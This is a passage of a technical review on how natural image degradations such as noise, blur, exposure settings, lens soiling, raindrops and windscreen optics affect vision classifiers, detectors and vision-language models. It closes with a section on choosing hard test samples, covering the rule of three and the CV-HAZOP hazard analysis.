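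Texture reliance is only a partial explanation, since blur removes fine texture too. Noise also creates detail that isn't there, which is plausibly another part of the explanation. Suppose a flat grey wall has a pixel value of 100 everywhere. Noise of up to 20 either way can make neighbouring pixels differ by 40, so the wall resembles a rough surface. Blur leaves the wall unchanged and softens real edges without adding false ones.

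Kamann and Rother's camera-like noise, which is stronger in dark areas, did much less damage than Gaussian noise, but it was also weaker overall. Its signal-to-noise ratio was 14.4 at the third severity, while that of Gaussian noise was already down to 13.2 at the first. At least part of the gap between Xception-71's scores, 50.2 with camera-like noise and 14.9 with Gaussian noise, is therefore due to the amount of noise rather than its realism.

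### Blur and vision-language models

Saxena and colleagues give the broadest recent figures for vision-language models. On average, the nine models they tested answered about 41% of MMBench questions correctly without the picture and 88% with it, a gain of about 47 points. A mild frosted-glass blur lowered their average accuracy by 8.1 points, roughly a sixth of that gain.

Stronger blur can degrade models much more. Of the 42 corruptions that Saxena and colleagues tested at high severity, zoom blur was among the three most damaging. It smears the image outwards from the centre, in a pattern similar to the blur from driving forward during an exposure. For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a road sign 10 m ahead and 5 m to the side appears 1,000 pixels from the image centre. If the car travels at 30 m/s and the exposure lasts 10 ms, the sign smears by about 30 pixels, while the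 road far ahead stays sharp.

The choice of questions can hide such losses, because a model that hardly uses the image is little affected when the image gets worse. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test with college-level questions, seeing the image raised the same models' scores by only 7 to 17 points. Averaged over all the settings, Qwen3-VL-4B scored about half a point higher on degraded images than on clean ones.

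*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compressed to 4-bit numbers, with SmolVLM2-500M, which has about a fifteenth as many parameters. Erol picked 100 images that both models had handled correctly when clean, so every error was a harmful flip. Each model got 3 of the 100 wrong under the same Gaussian blur.

The blur in this test was mild. Its nominal spread was 2 pixels, but Erol used a kernel only five pixels wide, which cut off the tails and left an effective spread of about 1.3 pixels. Three errors each are also too few to show that the two models are equally robust. Erol's further comparisons imply that the uncompressed 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost none of the images and a 3-billion-parameter version lost four. These differences are too small to support a conclusion about the effect of model size or compression.

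### Testing exposure with a real camera

Many exposure tests alter finished images, and some use gamma correction, which raises each pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1) to a fixed power. Saxena and colleagues included both brightness and gamma changes. Gamma correction leaves 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, so unlike real overexposure, it never clips a highlight. With a power of 0.5, two parts of a white van with the values 0.8 and 0.9 become 0.89 and 0.95. The door seam between them remains visible, whereas real overexposure could clip both to 1 and erase it.

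Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, avoided the problem by physical recapture, or photographing a displayed test image with a real camera. They put a large screen in a dark room and showed 2,000 pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They photographed each picture with the ceiling lamps on and off. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

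For the 1,000 pictures in the test half, they combined three values of each camera setting:

- **ISO**, which controls how strongly the camera amplifies the signal: 250, 2,000 and 16,000.
- **Shutter time:** 1/1000, 1/60 and 1/4 of a second.
- **Aperture:** f/16, f/9 and f/5, from narrow to wide.

These make 27 combinations. They also took five shots of each picture with automatic exposure, in which the camera chooses the settings itself.

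The amplification varies 64-fold, the shutter time 250-fold and the light through the aperture about tenfold, so the brightest combination gives a signal about 160,000 times as strong as the darkest. No well-designed camera would use most of these settings in a given scene, so the average over all 27 is a stress-test result, not an estimate of everyday losses.

The pictures on the screen were also still, so a quarter-second exposure adds no motion blur. The same exposure would smear a car crossing 20 m away at 10 m/s across 250 pixels.

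The next table shows the accuracy of six classifiers. The last column uses the single combination of settings that worked best for each model. Baek and colleagues chose it based on results from the test images themselves, so the column shows an upper limit on the accuracy possible with a fixed setting.

| Model | Original image | Automatic exposure | Average of 27 settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
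| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 87.6 | 41.1 | 54.3 | 83.3 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.3 | 62.0 | 66.2 | 86.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 89.0 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

At the best setting, most of these models came within a few points of their accuracy on the original images. Photographing a screen therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, and the large losses elsewhere in the table came mainly from the settings.

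### Automatic exposure against the best setting

For ResNet-50, automatic exposure was 48 points worse than the best setting and 18 points worse than the average of all 27 settings, including the extreme ones. Baek and colleagues argue that automatic exposure is designed to produce images that look good to people, while a network needs images that resemble its training data. As evidence, they point out that some photographs taken at the best settings were so light that people struggled to make out the objects.

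The dark room may also explain the result, which would make it less general. A camera that measures the brightness of its whole view raises its exposure to compensate for black surroundings, and may overexpose a bright screen. Consistent with this, ResNet-50 did better under automatic exposure with the lamps on (34.4%) than with them off (30.0%), but the difference is small.

A second dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, has 192,000 photographs and shows that the result depends on the scene. For *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) printed the same 1,000 test pictures on A4 sheets and photographed them from 28 cm away under six lighting arrangements. The 2024 experiment used glowing objects, which resemble traffic lights more than pedestrians. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), a study of camera control for vision-language models, calls the prints the more realistic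 test because their appearance depends on the light in the room.

The table gives the average accuracy of twelve classifiers on both datasets.

| How the photograph was chosen | Screen | Prints |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8 | 34.2 |
| Random choice among 27 settings | 65.6 | 21.4 |
| One fixed setting for every model and scene | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| The photograph on which the model is most confident | 85.6 | 59.8 |
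| Any of the 27 gives the right answer | 95.4 | 77.3 |

On prints, automatic exposure scored about 13 points higher than a random setting, so it isn't generally worse than chance. It scored 24 points lower than a well-chosen fixed setting, but that setting suited a studio with a few lamps. A car drives both in sunlight and at night, and a fixed exposure that works in one would fail in the other.

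The last row counts a success if any of 27 attempts is right, and a model with so many attempts will sometimes be right by luck. Its figure exceeds the 90.7% that the same models reached on the original images, but for this reason it doesn't show that rephotographed images can be better than the originals. A real system could use the method in the row above, because it needs no labels. The camera takes several photographs, and the system keeps the one that the classifier labels with the highest confidence. Baek and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated model can have high confidence on a poor photograph.

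Capturing all 27 photographs took 2.4 seconds, which is far too long in traffic. Using only the 18 shortest exposures cut this to 0.16 seconds, but a car at 30 m/s still travels almost 5 m in that time.

There is less evidence for other tasks. Baek and colleagues show a few photographs of dogs that two object detectors and two segmentation networks missed under automatic exposure but found with a setting chosen by confidence. These are illustrations, so they don't show how often a detector would fail.

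### Too dark or too bright

The search for faster methods also produced some evidence on underexposure. One of Baek and colleagues' methods used the settings with the shortest shutter times first, so when limited to one photograph, it used a random setting with a shutter time of 1/1000 of a second. Under this limit, ResNet-18, a small network, reached 42.5% accuracy on the screen but only 0.6% on the prints, close to the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 classes.

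The shutter time was the same in both cases, and the main difference was the light. A thousandth of a second collects plenty from a glowing screen and very little from a sheet of paper under a lamp. Longer exposures then helped a great deal on the prints:

| Photographs available for each print | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine settings at 1/1000 s | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| The same, plus nine at 1/60 s | 25.1 | 31.4 |
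| The same, plus nine at 1/4 s | 34.6 | 39.6 |
| Original image, for comparison | 80.4 | 84.9 |

Each row uses the photograph on which the network was most confident. The settings in every row included high amplification and a wide aperture, but neither could make up for the missing light at 1/1000 of a second.

This shows that underexposure can make a classifier fail completely, but not that underexposure is generally worse than overexposure, because the 27 settings may have underexposed these prints more severely than they overexposed them. A fair comparison would shift the exposure of the same scene by an equal number of stops in each direction from its best exposure.

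Even strong digital darkening lowered the scores of Saxena and colleagues' models by only 1.6 points. This doesn't contradict the previous result, because those models were newer and the change in exposure was probably much weaker. Digital darkening also lacks the noise of a real short exposure.

### Noise, clipping and unfamiliar images

A dark photograph combines low brightness with noise, and the two may do different amounts of harm. Kamann and Rother's camera-like noise isolates one of them. They add random values to the light level and then convert the result back to pixel values, with the formula

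$$I = \log_2\big(2^{\Phi} + w\,(N_l + N_c)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the clean pixel value between 0 and 1, $N_l$ is noise that all three colour channels share, $N_c$ is separate noise for each channel, and $w$ sets the strength. For weak noise, the change in $I$ is proportional to $1/2^{\Phi}$, so a black pixel becomes twice as noisy as a white one.

At normal brightness, this noise alone lowered mIoU by about 46 points for ResNet-50 and about 28 for Xception-71. It could account for much of the loss of accuracy in dark images, at least for networks of that generation. Newer vision-language models seem less sensitive. Saxena and colleagues report that they often performed well even with severe noise, although answering a multiple-choice question is easier than labelling every pixel.

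There is less evidence about clipping on its own. It destroys detail, as the white van shows, but an object can remain recognisable by its outline. Some classifiers did well on the very light photographs, which suggests that moderate overexposure often leaves enough information to recognise an object.

Some of the loss occurs because the network is unfamiliar with degraded images, not because information is missing. Baek and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures, and it averaged 49.6% accuracy on the ImageNet-ES test photographs. When they replaced half of the training pictures with rephotographed ones, this rose to 55.8%, and accuracy on the original images stayed at about 86%. The test photographs were the same in both cases, so missing information cannot explain those 6 points. The remaining gap of 30 points may be due partly to missing information and partly to training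 that was too brief or too narrow.

Aggressive digital changes to the training pictures didn't help. With them, the network scored 49.1% on the photographs.

### Fine detail and small objects

If blur harms models by removing fine detail, it should matter most for questions that depend on detail. Sui and colleagues found a pattern like this when they picked corruption-sensitive questions for their test from a pool of 4,000. Questions about web pages, maps and charts made up a larger share of the selection than of the pool, while questions about driving or the general content of a picture made up a smaller share. The evidence is indirect, because they considered all types of corruption together and also favoured questions that differed from those already chosen.

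The same amount of blur degrades distant objects more because they span fewer pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a pedestrian half a metre wide spans 50 pixels at 20 m but only 10 at 100 m. If the car turns at 30 degrees per second, a 10 ms exposure smears both by about 10 pixels. This softens the nearer pedestrian's edges but turns the farther one into a streak about 20 pixels wide, with full contrast only in the middle.

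An object's own movement is different. Its smear is $fvt/Z$ pixels long and its width is $fW/Z$ pixels, where $W$ is its real width, so the smear as a share of the width is

$$\frac{f v t / Z}{f W / Z} = \frac{v t}{W}$$

and the distance cancels out. A cyclist 1.8 m long who crosses at 5 m/s smears by about 3% of her length, whether she is near or far. Kamann and Rother applied motion blur and defocus from ImageNet-C, which treats the whole image alike. That imitates a turning camera or a lens out of focus, and it is hard on distant objects. It exaggerates what happens to distant traffic when the camera itself is steady.

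One experiment supports the explanation based on small objects. DeepLabv3+ uses atrous convolutions, which are filters that skip pixels. After a three-pixel blur, the values at an edge might be 0, 0, 30, 60, 90, 90. Neighbours differ by at most 30, but pixels three places apart can still differ by 90, so a filter with gaps receives a stronger signal.

When Kamann and Rother replaced these filters with ordinary ones in the ResNet-101 version and retrained it, its score on defocused Cityscapes images fell by 3.8 points. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, the filters gave no protection against blur. Kamann and Rother attribute the difference to small, distant objects, which are common in Cityscapes and rare in PASCAL VOC.

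### The resolution of the image encoder

Many vision-language models shrink an image before they analyse it. Reducing a frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 384 shrinks a 10-pixel smear to 2 pixels, but it also shrinks a pedestrian from 20 pixels wide to 4. A model that does this may seem stable under blur only because the shrinking already removes the detail that blur would remove.

Higher resolution seems to help overall. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared CLIP-type networks, which match images to text, in six fields. Networks with higher resolution or finer patches (the tiles into which they cut an image) were generally more robust. A language model chose a mix of corruptions for each field, so the finding isn't specific to blur.

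Erol expected blur to affect the small SmolVLM2 more than the Qwen model, because SmolVLM2's encoder has a fixed resolution, while Qwen splits large images into a variable number of tiles. The equal losses of 3 images in 100 don't support that idea, but they don't refute it either, because the blur was weak and the models also differed in size, design and numerical precision.

The largest losses in the test by Saxena and colleagues suggest that resampling can harm performance more than blur does, so a test of a complete system should include the system's own resizing step.

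### Do larger models and models with better clean scores lose less?

Larger models lose less in most model families, but the family matters more than size. The next table lists the nine models that Saxena and colleagues compared on MMBench. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Losses are in percentage points over all 133 settings, which include many changes besides blur and exposure.

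| Model | Clean accuracy | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 1.9 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 | 2.5 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 1.7 | 29.4 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 3.5 | 30.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 2.7 | 29.4 |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5 | 2.4 | 33.1 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 2.1 | 33.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3 | 2.8 | 32.1 |

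In each family with several sizes, the largest model lost the least accuracy on average. But the smallest Qwen model lost less than the 14-billion-parameter InternVL model, and its worst-case loss was the smallest of all nine models. Clean accuracy only loosely predicts the average loss. The correlation is about −0.5, which is uncertain with only nine models.

The camera experiments show a stronger trend. Under automatic exposure on the screen, ResNet-50 lost 54 points, while the much larger and newer DINOv2-g lost 10. DINOv2-g also trained on far more images, so its smaller loss may be due to the data as much as to its size. Larger models did not always do better. EfficientNet-B3, with 12 million parameters, slightly outperformed SwinV2-B, with 88 million, although SwinV2-B was almost 4 points better on the original images.

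Kamann and Rother found that, within the DeepLabv3+ design, networks that scored higher on clean images usually lost less when the images were degraded. This pattern did not hold across other designs. GSCNN had the highest clean-image score of the twelve networks, 80.9, but lost 22 points under motion blur, while Xception-71 lost 14.5.

Tuning a network for clean images can make it less robust. Kamann and Rother tested a component that an automatic search had designed to maximize the score on clean images. In Xception-71, the component raised mIoU on clean images from 78.6 to 78.8 but lowered mIoU under defocus from 60.9 to 59.4. In MobileNet-V2, it lowered mIoU under defocus by 6.8 points.

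Two models with the same accuracy on clean images can also differ widely when capture conditions change. OpenCLIP-h and DINOv2-g both classified about 95% of the original Tiny-ImageNet pictures correctly, but on the prints under automatic exposure, OpenCLIP-h scored 45.5% and DINOv2-g scored 62.8%.

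## What do dirt, water and the windscreen itself do to perception?

Defocus and exposure errors usually affect the whole image, whereas dirt or water on the glass affects part of it and leaves the rest sharp. A dried splash also stays at the same place in the image while the scene moves behind it. Soiling can hide a real object, and its outline or the light it scatters can look like an object that isn't there.

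### A spot that stays in place

A fixed spot is often harmless on a moving car. A parked van by the roadside drifts towards the edge of the image as the camera approaches, so it passes behind the spot and comes out again. A system that tracks objects from frame to frame can still follow the van while the spot hides it.

An object on a collision course, by contrast, can stay hidden behind the same patch of dirt until it is close. If a car and a pedestrian are going to collide and both keep a constant speed and direction, the pedestrian's direction from the car does not change, so she stays at the same place in the image and only gets larger in it. The 10 mm blob of mud from the first section blacks out a disc about 270 pixels wide. A pedestrian 1.7 m tall and half a metre wide would fit inside that disc until she was about 13 m away, which at a closing speed of 10 m/s leaves 1.3 seconds before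 the collision. A test on single images would count her as one missed pedestrian among many, without showing how long she stayed hidden.

Water behaves differently from dirt because it moves. *Let's Get Dirty* (Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues, 2019) classes dried mud as static soiling, and water and foam as dynamic soiling. It also separates opaque soiling from semi-transparent soiling, such as a smear or a water film, which weakens the image but leaves enough that a better model might still interpret it. In one example, a network finds a bus behind a water drop but mislabels much of the road in the same region.

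### Raindrops

A raindrop on the glass acts as a small, strong lens. It gathers light from a wide angle and forms a tiny upside-down image of the scene, so a drop in front of the dark road may show bright sky. A camera focused on the distance blurs that image into a pale patch. At night, a street lamp seen through the drop can become a glowing disc.

Luo, Xu and colleagues, in *Impact of Raindrops on Camera-Based Detection in Software-Defined Vehicles*, compared four shapes of raindrop. They identified the shapes in the few rainy recordings of BDD100K, a large driving dataset, added them to its dry images, and counted how many objects the detector YOLOv7 found. Many tiny drops reduced detections the most. Across day and night images, the detector found 25% to 36% fewer cars, 73% to 97% fewer people and 81% to 94% fewer traffic lights. With larger round drops, it found only 8% to 11% fewer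 cars, possibly because these drops leave more of the image untouched.

Flat drops raised the number of traffic lights YOLOv7 detected by 32% in one of the two lighting conditions. This suggests that the detector mistook drops for lights, but the count can't prove it, because missed lights and false ones partly cancel out. Luo and colleagues used YOLOv7's output on the dry images as ground truth, so the experiment measured the stability of its detections, not their accuracy. Their formula multiplies the image by a drop-shaped template and has no term for refraction.

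Rain in the air also impairs object detection, and wiping the glass would not remove this part of the loss. *A Study on the Impact of Rain on Object Detection* (Geever, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of rain between the camera and the target, controlling other influences as far as possible. The rain did more harm at larger distances, and the amount varied between models.

### Scratches and reflections

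Scratches are permanent, and they probably do the most harm by scattering light from the sun or headlamps. They also appear as faint, wide shadows, like the speck on the windscreen in the first section. At the same distance from the same camera as that speck, a scratch 0.1 mm wide would dim a band about 130 pixels wide by about 4% at most. Test software often draws scratches as thin, crisp lines instead.

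The windscreen reflects at least about 8% of the light from the dashboard towards the camera. This light lowers the contrast of the scene, as the veil from dirt does.

Unlike dirt, an object reflected in the windscreen, such as a sheet of white paper on the dashboard, keeps a recognisable shape. Its light travels perhaps 70 cm to the camera, so by the defocus formula each point spreads over about 9 pixels, compared with about 124 for a point on the windscreen. A detector might therefore mistake the reflection for a real object. Carmakers can block much of this light with a dark hood under the camera. Few studies seem to have measured how reflections alone affect a detector.

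### How researchers make soiled images

The most direct method is to dirty a real camera. Uřičář and colleagues applied random patterns of soiling to lenses, had drivers take the cars out for a while, and repeated this several times. The method is slow, and it produces no clean version of the same image, so a paired test is impossible. People also find it hard to mark where the dirt ends, because its edge fades gradually. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) found such imprecise labels in WoodScape, a public dataset with real soiled images, as well as data leakage between its parts.

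Software can add dirt to clean images, so each soiled image has a matching clean one. *Let's Get Dirty* did this with CycleGAN, a generative model in which one network turns clean images into soiled ones and another turns them back. Training pushes the round trip to reproduce the original image, so the method needs no pairs of clean and soiled photographs.

CycleGAN alters the whole picture, however, and a fair test requires the clean regions to stay unchanged. Uřičář and colleagues therefore used a third network to find the soiled region in the generated image. They softened the edge of that region and used it as the mask in the mixing formula from the first section to copy only the dirt onto the original image. A later version of the method creates new dirt shapes by blending the compressed descriptions of two real ones.

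People without expert knowledge couldn't tell the generated soiled images from real ones. But when Uřičář and colleagues trained a network to find dirt using only generated images, it scored 47.4% on 2,000 real images, compared with 74.0% for a network trained on real images. So generated dirt can look real to people and still lack much of the variety of real dirt. Training on both real and generated images raised the score to 91.7%, which shows that generated images were useful as a supplement.

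### Occluded nuScenes

Pasting masks is simpler than training a generative model, and *Occluded nuScenes* shows how much then depends on the details. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues gave it four camera effects: the brightness-weighted dirt patches described in the first section, water blur, scratches, and a haze in the shape of real WoodScape soiling. To place the dirt, the software divides each image into a grid of 10 by 10 cells and scatters patches at random within each cell. It combines three layers of patches, $M_0$ to $M_2$:

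$$I' = \text{clip}\Big(I + \alpha \sum_{k=0}^{2} M_k\Big)$$

Here $I$ is the clean image, and "clip" keeps the pixel values between 0 and 255. The opacity $\alpha$ ranges from 0.1 for light dirt to 0.3 for heavy dirt, and the density of the patches also varies.

The formula only adds and subtracts values, but real dirt also blocks a fraction of the light. Suppose two neighbouring points have the values 140 and 180. If the layers subtract 60 from both, the results are 80 and 120, which are still 40 apart. Dirt that lets half the light through would leave 70 and 90, a difference of 20. In the formula, detail disappears only where clipping removes it or the pattern of the patches obscures it.

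The severities aren't comparable between effects either. Kumar and colleagues measured structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images and falls when local structure or contrast changes. The table gives the average fall in this score.

| Effect | Light | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Water blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

Heavy water blur changes the image about as much as light dirt. The first two levels of water blur are almost the same. Scratches lowered the score by 0.34 on average, while the WoodScape haze lowered it by only 0.074.

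### How much accuracy models lose

The next table collects results from three studies. The first two rows come from Uřičář and colleagues, and the next three from *Occluded nuScenes*. The last two come from *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025), a related experiment by some of the same researchers. The last five rows concern models that combine several views into a map seen from above. Mean average precision (mAP), the usual score for object boxes, rises when a detector finds more objects and falls when it produces false boxes.

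| Model and task | Soiling | Clean | Soiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+, pixel labels on WoodScape (mIoU) | Generated dirt | 56.6 | 34.8 |
| DeepLabv3+, pixel labels on Cityscapes (mIoU) | Generated dirt | 38.1 | 26.6 |
| SimpleBEV, vehicle areas (IoU) | Occluded nuScenes | 47.4 | 34.3 |
| BEVCar, map areas (mIoU) | Occluded nuScenes | 70.9 | 60.1 |
| BEVFusion, 3D boxes (mAP) | Occluded nuScenes | 56.6 | 48.6 |
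| BEVFusion, cameras only (mAP) | Blur in WoodScape shapes | 35.6 | 20.9 |
| BEVFusion, soiled cameras and clean lidar (mAP) | Blur in WoodScape shapes | 68.5 | 65.7 |

The figures from *Occluded nuScenes* confirm that its degradations affect perception, but they don't separate dirt from water or light soiling from heavy, so they can't show which kind is worst.

In the last row, BEVFusion lost under 3 points when it also had clean lidar, but the soiling removed about three quarters of what the cameras contributed. The model scored 64.7 with lidar alone; clean cameras added 3.8 points to that and soiled cameras only 1.0. Lidar also can't replace a camera for reading the colour of a traffic light, which this test didn't cover. Kumar and colleagues didn't degrade both sensors at once, as a spray of muddy water might.

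The simulated blur may itself have added to the loss. With $M$ equal to 1 in the soiled region and 0 elsewhere, and $G$ as the blur kernel, the formula in the BEVFusion study is

$$I' = I\,(1 - M) + G * (I M)$$

A smear that only blurs should not change the image of a plain grey wall with a pixel value of 100. But in this formula, the blur spreads light out of the soiled region and none comes back in, so the value falls to about 50 just inside a straight edge of the region and rises to about 150 just outside it. If the software follows the formula exactly, it draws a strong false outline around each smear.

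On WoodScape, training on soiled images raised DeepLabv3+'s score from 34.8 to 48.2 on soiled images but lowered it from 56.6 to 52.1 on clean ones. On Cityscapes, the retrained network scored higher on soiled images (38.0) than on clean ones (35.5). Part of the gain on soiled images may come from guessing what lay behind the dirt, because the training labels included those hidden areas. Uřičář and colleagues warn that such filled-in labels are less reliable.

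The amount of soiling also matters. In *Automotive DNN-Based Object Detection in the Presence of Lens Obstruction* (2025), Baris, Li and colleagues combined simulated obstruction with video compression, which cars may need in order to carry data from many cameras. Vehicle detection was stable when they compressed clean video at ratios of up to 70 to 1, but with obstruction, accuracy fell by 7% to 90%. Retraining improved performance by up to 35%, but losses still reached 90% when the obstruction affected more than 80% of the pixels.

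All the losses in the table, and those that Baris and colleagues and Luo and colleagues measured, come from simulated dirt or water. The WoodScape shapes are real, but software added the blur inside them. These experiments show that local obstructions can seriously degrade perception models, but not how much accuracy a model loses behind an ordinary dirty windscreen. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their overlays only approximate real soiling.

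### The windscreen as a lens

Even a spotless windscreen changes the image, because curved glass acts as a weak lens. Glassmakers have traditionally checked a windscreen's refractive power, which is how strongly it makes parallel rays converge or spread. In *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms*, Wolf, Ulrich and Braun (2023) explain how a windscreen can pass this check and still blur the image.

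Let $W(x, y)$ be the error in the length of the light's path at each point of the glass. Refractive power is the curvature of $W$, and the industry sets limits for it in the horizontal and vertical directions:

$$D_x = \frac{\partial^2 W}{\partial x^2}, \qquad D_y = \frac{\partial^2 W}{\partial y^2}$$

Now suppose that $W = cxy$. Both second derivatives are zero, so the glass appears perfect. But along the diagonals, with $u = (x+y)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (x-y)/\sqrt{2}$, the same error is

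$$W = \frac{c}{2}\,(u^2 - v^2)$$

The glass therefore has refractive power $c$ along one diagonal and $-c$ along the other, which opticians call oblique astigmatism. Only a measurement in another direction would reveal it.

Suppliers have begun to use a different measure, the modulation transfer function (MTF), which gives the share of contrast that survives in stripes of a given fineness. Wolf and colleagues argue that nobody can judge a windscreen by measuring its MTF without the camera, because the lens and the glass each shift the focus and the shifts add up. Glass that shifts the focus 10 µm forward cancels the error of a lens that focuses 10 µm too far back, but doubles the error of a lens that focuses 10 µm too far forward.

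One camera showed both effects. With a windscreen in front of it, the MTF at the top and bottom edges of a test square fell from 52% to 39%. At the left and right edges, it rose from 45% and 47% to 52% and 54%, so the glass had sharpened the picture in one direction, as spectacles would.

Wolf, Ulrich and Kapoor (2023) tested whether optical measures predict a network's performance in *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations*. They simulated different windscreens by adding random amounts of defocus and two kinds of astigmatism to street images. One network had been trained on images from a camera on a car's roof, which therefore contained no windscreen effects. The other was a multi-task driving model from CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company.

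Refractive power did not reliably predict the first network's mIoU, and neither did the MTF at one standard fineness, stripes that repeat every four pixels. The MTF at that fineness was also a poor guide to the CARIAD model's performance. Measuring at a single fineness can mislead because two windscreens that both keep 40% of the contrast there may keep 80% and 50% in coarser detail. The Strehl ratio, which compares the area under the whole MTF curve with that of a perfect lens, followed performance more closely, as did a new measure that squares the MTF before taking the area.

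The blur also made the first network more overconfident, because its accuracy fell faster than its confidence. *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving* (2024), a later paper on windscreens, reports that a correction step reduces this mismatch if it uses measurements of the glass's optical errors.

These results come from simulated windscreens and small batches of 40 and 20 images, so they are better evidence against the old measures than for the new ones. They also don't show that today's windscreens are too poor for the networks. Wolf, Ulrich and Braun say nobody yet knows what optical quality the networks need.

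### Clearing the lens with air

One way to keep rain off the lenses of cameras outside the car is to blow air across them. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal, 2026) describes a system built for less than 100 euros from a blower, tubes and nozzles. The blower has a top air speed of 338 km/h, and a flat nozzle beside each lens directs a curtain of air across it to scatter the drops.

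They tested it on one camera of a research vehicle in real rain in December. For each condition, they recorded 100 seconds of video, split it into ten-second intervals and calculated the share of frames in which YOLOv4-tiny, a small, fast detector, found a pedestrian who was in view.

| Condition | Pedestrian detected |
|---|---|
| No rain | 100% |
| Rain, no air | 8.3% |
| Rain, with air | 41.6% |

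The air recovered about 36% of the loss. Some of the remaining misses may be due to drops the air didn't clear or to rain between the camera and the pedestrian, which the air can't remove.

This is direct evidence that real water on and in front of a camera can almost disable a detector, but it comes from one small model and less than two minutes of video per condition. The three recordings were also made separately, so the rain, the light or the pedestrian's position may have differed between them. Filming the same pedestrian in the same rain with two identical cameras side by side, only one with an air nozzle, would show the air's effect more clearly.

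## Why does an ordinary test set miss these weaknesses, and how should hard samples be chosen?

A detector can miss a pedestrian in nine out of ten rainy frames and still score well on an ordinary test set, because few of the set's images have water on the lens. Adding random images increases that number only slowly, so testers can instead add targeted hard samples, which are images that contain a known cause of failure or that testers have reason to expect the detector to fail on.

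### The arithmetic of rare hazards

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 0.5% of the images from a car's camera show a smudged windscreen, and that a classifier is right on 95% of the other images but on only 50% of the smudged ones. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.995 \times 95\% + 0.005 \times 50\% = 94.775\%$$

That is only 0.225 points lower than without the smudges. A tester who draws 1,000 images at random won't notice the drop, because accuracy typically varies by about 0.7 points from one such draw to the next.

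Scoring the smudged images separately would expose the problem, but 1,000 random images contain only about five of them. The standard error, which is the typical gap between a measured accuracy and the true one, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

for a true accuracy $p$ and $n$ images. With $p = 0.5$, it is about 22 points for five images and 5 points for 100. A model that is right half the time will get at least four out of five images right in 19% of such tests, so it can easily look much better than it is. To find 100 smudged images by random sampling, someone has to look through about 20,000.

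A model that passes every smudged image in a test set may still fail on others. If it fails on a share $q$ of smudged images, the probability that it passes $n$ of them without a failure is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% gives $q \approx 3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 smudged images without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

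The rule applies only if the 300 images are independent draws from the smudged images the system will meet in use. Three hundred successive video frames might cover ten seconds behind one smudge, and would provide little more evidence than a single image. Images of 300 mild smudges would also give no assurance about heavy ones.

### Choosing by cause, not by error

The quickest way to collect hard images is to run a model and keep the images it gets wrong. These are useful for debugging but make a poor test for comparing models. Suppose models A and B are each right on 90% of images and make unrelated mistakes. On the images that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B about 90%, although they are equally good. The set will also include mislabelled images, on which A may have been right.

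Selecting images because they lower a model's score has a milder form of the same problem. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) look for gaps in a test set, such as missing combinations of weather and lighting, fill them with new images, and check whether the model's score falls. The score fell in their trials with stop signs and railway tracks, and they conclude that the new images revealed weaknesses.

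That conclusion holds only if the new images are correctly labelled and show conditions in which the system will work, because wrong labels also lower the score. The search for gaps can also suggest absurd cases, such as their example of a sunny scene with snow and a rainbow, and they advise filtering suggestions by how likely each is in real life. Other methods pick images by how a model responds to synthetically corrupted versions of them.

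The alternative is to start from a visual hazard, a property of a scene or image that can make a vision algorithm fail. The tester writes down the hazard, finds images that contain it, and only then runs the model. Images that the model handles well stay in the set, because successes are also test results.

### How CV-HAZOP works

This approach needs a list of hazards. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues made one for *CV-HAZOP* (2015) by adapting hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), an established safety engineering method. In a HAZOP, experts divide a system into parts, list each part's parameters, and ask what would happen if each parameter deviated from what the designers intended.

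They began with a generic model of how information flows through a vision system. Light leaves a source, travels through a medium such as air, interacts with objects and reaches a camera, which turns it into data for an algorithm. A hazard is anything that causes information to be lost on the way, and they assigned each hazard to the place where the loss first occurs.

They divided this model into seven parts: light sources, the medium, single objects, interactions between objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. They described the parts with 52 parameters. The parameters for the medium, for example, are its transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles.

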